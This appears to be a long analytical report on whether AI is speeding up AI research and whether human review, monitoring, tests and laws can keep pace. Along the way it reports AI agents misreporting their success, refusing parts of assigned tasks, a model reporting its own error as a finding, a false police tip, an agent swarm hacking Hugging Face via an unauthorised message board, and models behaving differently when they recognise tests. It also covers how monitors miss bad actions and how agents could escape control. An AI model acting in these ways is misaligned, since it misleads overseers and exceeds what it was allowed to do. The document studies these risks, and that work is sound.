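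Readers therefore have to trust METR, which METR itself regrets. It had some reasons to be lenient. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. However, during public calls for a slowdown, Anthropic had little to gain from a finding that its research was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that he shared many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

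Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Anthropic's public statements were vaguer than its private ones. The risk report it published in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by July.

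### What researchers report about their own speed

Surveys are easy to run, and their questions are at least directly about AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview and reported about a fourfold productivity gain. By October, staff put the gain from their most capable internal model at twelvefold on average, but they did so in informal polls, voting with emoji. METR treats the twelvefold figure as very loose evidence, although Cotra's back-calculation gave a result close to it.

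A fourfold gain is an extraordinary claim if it means researcher uplift, which is measured across a researcher's work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes an uplift of that size as very unlikely.

People may have confused speed with value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to the team with it (value). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week, but the project gains little if nobody needed the dashboard.

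The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and if speed overstates value as much there as in the survey, the fourfold gain shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.7 and the twelvefold gain to between 5.6 and 8. The lower range includes Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which is based on the eightfold rise in merged code. The ratio of speed to value may be different at Anthropic, because its staff use better models and do different work.

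Respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. The estimates rise steadily, with no sign that respondents expect the benefit to compound.

METR doubts its own results, partly because only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had guessed before. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could check public work from two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests that people believe what they report, even if they are wrong.

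Companies have made such surveys harder to interpret than necessary. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic later asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, and four said yes (METR, 2026). METR recommends that companies ask managers about the value of their teams' work, because managers are less likely than the workers to mistake being busy for doing useful work.

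### The 2025 randomised trial

The best reason to distrust these answers comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, with AI tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. This made the comparison fair, because easy tasks were equally likely to land in either group.

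This is the trial in which developers felt about 20% faster with AI and were about 20% slower, an error of 40 percentage points.

The slowdown is not evidence about models from late 2026. Developers may still overestimate their speed, though, because the likely causes remain: waiting for an agent is less tiring than writing code, and people easily forget the time they spent correcting its work. But an error of this size cannot account for all of a fourfold gain. If developers who felt 1.2 times as fast really worked at about 0.83 times their usual speed, they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and dividing the fourfold figure by that factor still leaves about 2.8.

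METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more developers from August 2025, and largely failed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were presumably the least willing to take part, so the trial probably understated the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which attracted a different group of developers. Its timings became unreliable when a developer ran several agents at once, because it is unclear how to divide an hour between simultaneous tasks.

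AI's effect becomes harder to measure just as it becomes important, because people who depend more on AI are less likely to agree to a fair test of what they can do without it.

### AI use, compute, hiring and chance

Figures on how much AI a company uses are weak evidence of results. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding agents grew a hundredfold, for example, so it must have started at 1% or less. The company clearly found the agents worth using, but a hundred times the compute could be bringing only twice the benefit. Counts of agents or experiments have the same limitation, because they also measure what goes into research. Only the index and the loss record measure its output.

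To work out why progress sped up, one would have to compare the explanations by what each would leave in the data.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| AI help | Teams that get a new model early speed up before the others | METR's guess of 80%, with its reasons redacted |
| More experiment compute | The pace rises and falls with the chips set aside for experiments | No long record of how Anthropic divides its compute |
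| Hiring | Progress follows headcount, after a delay for training | One researcher thought it the biggest factor |
| A new training method | One change of slope at each company, when it adopts the method | Fits OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 |
| Chance, or a slow period before | The faster trend weakens as more models appear | METR considers an unusually slow earlier period possible |

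Hiring alone is unlikely to explain the doubling of capability progress. By Greenblatt's formula, with a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, doubling progress through staff alone would take between 8 and 54 times as many researchers as usual. With more chips, the company would need far fewer researchers, but it would still need at least 2.6 times as much of both as normal growth would provide. If Anthropic normally grows as OpenAI did from 2022 to 2025, that means roughly ten times the computing power and six times the staff in a single year. METR saw the headcount, and is unlikely to have called AI the main cause if staff had grown that much. As Tadepalli argues, smaller increases could still explain a good part of the doubling.

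Anthropic could answer more of the question with an experiment. It already gives its employees new models before releasing them to the public, so it could give each model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early and compare how many compute multipliers the two halves find. The teams share their discoveries, which would make the difference harder to detect, and few companies in a race would hold back half of their researchers. METR has suggested a smaller experiment for a future survey, in which workers would say how much money they would want in exchange for losing AI for a month, and some of them, chosen at random, would actually lose it.

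Economists have made similar measurements outside the AI companies without running an experiment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared each firm's change after adoption with changes at other firms over the same months, which removes the effects of anything that affected all firms alike. Nobody can use this method on the frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them, they all adopted AI at nearly the same time, and they build much of it themselves.

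Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive at these firms, but only part of the gain showed up in the software the firms produced. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

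## How human supervision falls behind the volume of work

Slower code review held back the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, but people there were still checking the work. A company racing to build better models can avoid the delay by checking less.

### Supervision needed and supervision given

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of AI research if they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing output for errors. An oversight gap can open even at a company with enough capable reviewers, because the company may skip reviews to save time or money.

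Automation increases the need for oversight because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do. Agents may also make more errors, and if each new model is a bigger jump than the last, a bad decision about how to train it can do more harm. But a company that needs fewer researchers because of automation also has fewer people who could check the work, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that came from doing it themselves.

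Some effects of automation could help supervision keep up. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better models may make fewer mistakes. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on supervision, although Chan and colleagues point out that the researchers could also spend it on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

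Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects are larger. Researchers could find out by recording the defects in AI-generated work and sorting them by how closely people had reviewed each piece. If lightly reviewed work had no more defects than closely reviewed work of the same kind, the lighter review would be enough.

### Eight times the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while engineers directed and reviewed its work. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude writes it as well as they do. Review would then limit the pace, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the company reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

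Suppose reviewers used to read all the code, and output grows eightfold while review hours stay the same. Reviewers can then read 12.5% of the code as carefully as before, or read all of it but spend only five minutes on a change that used to get 40. If AI tools make reviewers 1.5 times faster, the share they can read carefully rises to 19%. An engineer who used to review code for five hours a week would need 40 hours to keep up, or about 27 with the AI tools.

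The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code probably overstates the gain in research, but it is closer to the increase in reviewers' workload, because they have to read the unnecessary code as well.

The number of mistakes that get through grows faster than the output. If the old code contained 100 bugs a month and reviewers caught 60, 40 got through. Eight times as much code of the same quality contains 800 bugs. Reviewers who can read only an eighth of it still catch 60, so 740 get through, more than 18 times as many. To bring that number back to 40, AI would have to write code with about an eighteenth as many bugs per line as human code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now only roughly as good as human code.

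Open-source projects provide some evidence of how reviewers respond to a growing volume of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose 2.8-fold. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. On changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36% of the 2024 level.

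Multiplying the rise in code by the fall in comments suggests that reviewers wrote only 10% to 30% more comments per contributor, for about three times as much code. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers' total attention had hardly grown. Accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter got less review of any kind. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, though the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

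Fewer comments may also mean that AI tools now catch small errors before a person looks. The data come from public projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published comparable figures for their own reviewers.

### AI that reviews AI

The obvious remedy is to have AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on the claude.ai website.

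In the example above, catching a third of the 740 bugs would still leave 493, about 12 times the original 40. The reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the 740 to get back to 40.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool because Anthropic tested it on bugs that excellent engineers had missed. It might catch far more of the ordinary bugs that nobody has looked for. But the result does not include the number of false alarms, and engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many. The test also covered older code, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote itself, because whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to overlook one.

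An automated reviewer that catches a third of the bugs people miss is well worth having, but it does not replace the seven eighths of human review that no longer happens.

### More than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much output people would have to supervise if a company ran 10,000 automated researchers. Each would produce about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so together they would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The automated researchers would therefore write about ten thousand times as much as those people could read.

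Lermen expects the ratio to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and if the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

The estimate assumes that the agents work at full speed around the clock and have enough computing power for their experiments. It also counts every token, and most of these would be working notes that nobody needs to read. But even if only one token in a thousand ends up in code, results or reports, that is still ten times as much as the thousand readers can manage, and four years later it would be more than a thousand times as much.

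The present gap is much smaller. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical employees could still read everything their agents write, but even for them it would take half the working week. The paper calls human attention the bottleneck. Employees have responded with what it calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing.

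Most such tools have to shorten the material. At Lermen's ratio of ten thousand to one, a summary would reduce a 300-page book to about nine words. What the supervisor learns then depends on the system that writes the summary, and agents do not always describe their own work accurately. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. At that rate, someone who supervises ten sessions a day would get about one such report every working week.

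Investigators have already had to rely on AI to read the transcripts of other AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about thirty years to read them. METR used AI to analyse them, which cost roughly $400,000, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for permission to process more text per minute. The investigators still doubted whether their AI's accounts of the other agents were truthful, and they wrote in their public report that the agents they relied on were often unreliable.

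METR was investigating one known incident and had a clear idea of what had gone wrong. Everyday supervision is harder because nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain a problem, or whether any do.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic has published figures on how it supervises its own agents. According to IT之家, the company runs two monitoring systems. The first checks actions before agents carry them out and can stop dangerous ones. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. The second examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

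Anthropic has automated monitoring on a very large scale, but people read only about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. If one in a thousand of the rest contained a serious problem, there would be about 100 serious problems a week that no person saw.

The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor fails to recognise bad behaviour. Telling which is true requires knowing how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this in a controlled copy of a company's research environment, where the company would instruct a model to interfere with the research and report the percentage of the model's attempts that the monitors caught. That percentage would be more informative than the billion decisions.

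These systems also look for misbehaviour, and most research errors are not misbehaviour. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low and then reported the resulting failures as a finding. Such a monitor might not stop an error like this. The figures also don't show whether anyone at the company understands the work that passed.

The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in may supply some of the missing numbers. Monitoring may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

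### Reading only what matters

Reviewing fifty transcripts a week might be enough if they were the fifty most important to check. People have always checked most carefully where mistakes do the most harm. For example, they review a change to the code that trains a model more carefully than a change to the colour of a button.

Targeting can make up for the shortage of review time, but not for the growth in the number of mistakes. In the bug example, if reviewers could find the eighth of the code that contained all 800 bugs, they would catch 480 instead of 60. They would still miss 320, eight times the original 40, because they miss the same share of a much larger number.

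However, some kinds of work may not have grown eightfold. If AI mainly produces more routine code, as Kwa's model assumes, the number of changes that could do serious harm may have risen much less. Reviewers could then still read all of those changes carefully and leave the rest to AI.

This works only if people can tell in advance which changes are dangerous, and often they cannot. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. Claude found the cause in about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. This is good evidence that AI can help fix mistakes, but few people would have flagged the upgrade as risky beforehand.

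A company therefore also needs to check some work at random to find out what its risk ratings miss. Random checks detect common problems well but rare ones poorly. If Anthropic's staff read 50 randomly chosen flagged transcripts every week for a year and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 contained a serious problem. Out of 5.2 million flagged transcripts a year, up to about 6,000 could still contain one.

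### Supervising work one no longer does

Supervisors can lose skill as well as run short of hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise the argument, automation can make a system harder to oversee because people's abilities fade when they stop using them. Yet the human operator still has to take over when the automation fails, which is when the job is hardest.

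Experienced researchers learned to spot a suspicious result by producing many results themselves, some of them wrong. If they stop doing that work, their judgement stays useful for a while but becomes outdated as the systems change. They may not notice this, since nothing tests their understanding as long as the agents do well.

People at the leading companies have begun to describe human supervision falling behind. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some of whom worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise AI. By May 2026, one employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. He adds, "I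 myself barely look at raw code anymore".

These are only a few people's impressions, but Bodkin and colleagues also cite better evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The experiments tested developers who were new to the library, so they do not show that experts lose skills they already have.

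Supervisors also pay less attention to a process that usually works. Lermen cites research on older kinds of automation in which people checked less and less after the first few results were right. A summary on the trading platform Webull gives a small example from Anthropic's own research, in which Claude agents refused to do parts of an assigned task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

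Hardly any programmers now read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. They can ignore this output because compiler bugs are rare. Chan and colleagues compare reliance on AI to this earlier loss of understanding, and note that higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. But an AI tool that seriously misreports its success in one session out of fifty does not yet warrant the same trust as a compiler.

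For now, understanding also makes the agents more useful. Anthropic found that the more understanding a worker brings to a coding agent, the more high-quality work the agent can do. A company that lets its researchers' expertise fade would lose some of the productivity it gained by delegating, so it has a commercial reason to maintain that expertise. But the loss would come slowly, while the benefit of delegating one more task is immediate.

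### Where the next supervisors learn

Today's senior researchers learned by doing junior research. If agents do most of it, new researchers have fewer chances to learn the same way.

Companies have started to hire accordingly. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude now does much of that work. Wilmers and colleagues confirm that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and find that hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

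The Decoder's headline overstates the evidence, because a fast-growing company can have more junior jobs in total even as their share of all its jobs falls. For jobs outside the AI companies, TechInformed reports that Anthropic's economists found only tentative signs of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no systematic rise in unemployment in those occupations.

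In its research agenda, Anthropic (2026) asks how people will become experts if AI absorbs the tasks that used to build expertise. Juniors may learn faster with an AI that answers every question, and they may learn judgement by supervising agents from their first day. Shen and Tamkin's results give reason to doubt that this happens automatically. Companies may have to give juniors some work without AI, even though an agent could finish it sooner.

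If it takes about eight years to train a senior researcher, a drop in junior hiring in 2026 will cause a shortage of senior researchers in the 2030s. How much the shortage matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI surpasses the best researchers by 2028, other problems will be more urgent. The shortage matters most if people continue to set the direction of research for decades, which is also when human supervision would be most useful.

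### Whether the bottleneck protects us

Narayanan's view that people do essential work between the tasks AI completes suggests a more hopeful interpretation of the bottleneck. If a person must understand and approve every change before it is used, unreviewed work has to wait, so slow review also slows the research. On this view, people worried about speed should welcome the human bottleneck as a safeguard, because it keeps output from getting ahead of supervision.

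The more human review holds research back, the less capability progress can speed up. This complicates the argument that speed is dangerous, because the review backlog and the speedup cannot both be at their worst. But review limits the speed only as long as the company makes work wait for it. Every day of waiting costs money and gives competitors time, so the company has a strong incentive to let more work through without a person reading it.

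Anthropic appears to be moving in that direction. Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he judges that Anthropic is on the third step and pushing towards the fourth. At the third, automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Human review is probably not slowing the company much, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

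A company can also require human approval and lose the protection that approval is meant to provide, because a person can approve work without understanding it. In the open-source projects, people still reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, but they left less than half as many comments per line.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether researchers understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and study it in advance. They would then question the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes, much like the oral defence of a thesis. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they would get too little notice to cram. They would have to explain how the work was designed, how the software behaves and why they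 made their main decisions, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can fully explain that.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depended on the work until the people responsible could show that they understood it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide what they don't know.

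A company could discover a widespread problem with a few random audits. If a fraction f of its projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure with 99% probability. When only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits, so auditors would need to look for warning signs such as long stretches of agent work that nobody inspected.

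Passing these audits would take time, because researchers could approve only as much work as they could explain. This would deliberately restore the bottleneck, which is the best argument for the audits and the main reason to expect resistance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition might lead companies to weaken the audits, and that few outside organisations have the expertise to run them. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may also hesitate to fail it. Nobody has tried the method yet, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot at one company, in which a failed audit would not stop development.

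## Tests, safeguards and laws that take fixed amounts of time

Faster AI research would be dangerous even if people understood and approved every piece of it. Review shows whether a model works as its makers intended, but it does not protect anyone else from what the model can do. Even if a company checked every line of code behind a model that finds security flaws, everyone who runs flawed software would still be exposed until somebody fixed the flaws.

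### How a six-month delay grows

Models keep improving during the response lag, the time it takes to get a working safeguard, test or rule. The progress they make is the lag multiplied by the pace. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the pace doubles, models make what used to be twelve months of progress before it is ready. On dprkay's reading of Anthropic's capability index, effective compute used to increase by a factor of about three in six months and now increases by a factor of about nine.

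Faster progress can also eliminate a company's safety margin. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and the company starts at the first signs of a dangerous skill. If models take eight months to get from those signs to real danger, the safeguard is ready two months early. If progress doubles in speed, they take four months, and the safeguard is two months late.

Dangers also overlap more when progress is faster. If a new danger appears every three months and each takes six months to deal with, two are open at any time, and doubling the pace raises that to four. This assumes the company has enough people to work on all of them at once. A single team that finishes one safeguard every three months could just keep up at the original pace, but at double the pace its backlog would grow by four a year.

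These calculations assume that dangerous capabilities speed up as much as capabilities in general, which nobody has shown. METR measured the doubling only on well-specified tasks, so the calculations are more likely to hold for hacking than for political manipulation.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why measuring it takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR runs each task six times, which makes about a thousand runs. These should take only a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check any run in which the model may have cheated.

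Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, as Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, notes in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). METR would need at least four to eight weeks to measure them one after another, even if it measured no other company's models. Even in May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured. Testers have to test a model to learn how much it differs from the last one, so they can't know beforehand which models are similar enough to skip.

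Models also reach the top of the range that a test can measure. Anthropic reports that they went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, they went from about 20% to near-perfect in fifteen months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but by 8 May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level.

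Time horizon estimates become imprecise near the top of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. The tests contain few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Small decisions about the analysis also matter more. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less (METR, March 2026).

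Forecasts are a poor substitute for measurements. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March Cotra considered that much too conservative.

Writing longer tasks would help, but this takes more time as models improve, and the tasks go out of date sooner when progress speeds up. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, models would catch up with tasks eight times as long as the best model can manage in about nine months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, catching up would have taken 21 months. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks to measure how long they take. A task eight times as long as 16 hours would take each of them more than three working weeks.

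METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

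Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and METR itself found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench. These gaps are a good reason to doubt forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, but they are less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker's code only has to work and nobody has to approve its style.

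Safety tests have the opposite weakness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A test that was reliable last year may need replacing even if no model has come close to a perfect score.

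### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

The best-documented case of a response lag is in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that several of them were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic writes that progress in security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and fix them.

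Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, the serious flaws it found had reached these stages.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws the model reported and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as it had estimated. Fixing a flaw took two weeks on average. Maintainers could have fixed most of the 530 within two weeks if they had been able to work on all of them at once, but their time was limited and they were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

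Anthropic gives two other reasons for the low number of fixes. By convention, the finder of a flaw gives maintainers 90 days before making it public, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fixes. Neither reason explains why most of the 6,202 flaws had not yet reached a maintainer.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), finds something "fishy" in the data and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. After five months, Anthropic's public record of the flaws had received only two bulk updates, and the security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in it. VulnCheck still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, but because of these problems with the data, the public cannot tell how long the average flaw now stays unfixed.

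Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If that is true, the lag is more worrying, because attackers could already be finding the same flaws with models that anyone can use. The project depends on defenders having a head start. If AI progress doubles in speed, a rival developer that would have needed a year to match a model like Mythos needs only six months, but the volunteers who fix bugs do not become twice as fast.

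### A false tip in Philadelphia

The response lag also includes the time it takes to detect a problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The incident was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

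The tip was marked as spam and did little damage. The remedy was also simple. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could have done two months earlier if it had known. At double the pace, two months bring four months' worth of progress, and by then a company may be running newer models with the same fault. A more capable model might also do more harm in that time, or leave fewer traces.

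### Deadlines in hours, laws in years

Some laws already set short deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At double the pace, 15 days bring only a month's worth of progress, so neither deadline adds much to the lag. But a company cannot report what it does not know about. If it takes two months to notice an incident, New York's shorter deadline gets the news to officials less than two weeks sooner than California's would. (The false tip in Philadelphia was probably too minor for either law to cover.)

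Changing the rules after an incident takes far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force forty months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the bill. If AI progress were twice as fast, forty months would bring more than six years' worth of progress at today's rate. Even a finished law can take time to have an effect. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

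Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators: acting too early can lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed to serious harm. Faster progress makes waiting riskier, but it does not necessarily produce the evidence sooner. A harm that takes a year to show up in crime figures or hospital records still takes a year when models improve twice as fast.

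Legislators can avoid part of the delay by leaving the details out of the law. SB 53 requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks, which they can revise in weeks. The drawback is that companies then write many of their own rules.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The best argument against worrying about this speed is that new capabilities take a long time to affect the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs still need years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,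 2025), pointing out that in some fields adoption lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

If they are right, many risks depend on the pace of adoption. Suppose hospitals take ten years to adopt a new kind of diagnostic software. Regulators then have about ten years to learn how it fails, and it hardly matters whether the next model arrives in six months or three. The same applies to risks from AI in courts, schools and banks, and to much of the risk to jobs.

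The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants to exploit a software flaw does not need a hospital or a bank to adopt anything. Slow adoption even helps the attacker, because a fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic describes a long lag between the release of a fix and its widespread use. To deal with such risks, Kapoor and colleagues want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence, rather than rely on slow adoption. In security, that would largely mean finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes faster.

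Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from models used inside the companies that build them. A developer's staff often start using a model before the public knows it exists. The tip in Philadelphia came from a model that Anthropic was running itself. The Hugging Face hack was more serious. According to METR's *研究*, a list of its research in Chinese, the agents were OpenAI's, and they coordinated on an unauthorised message board and kept up the attack for days. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risk of agents inside frontier companies escaping their developers' control.

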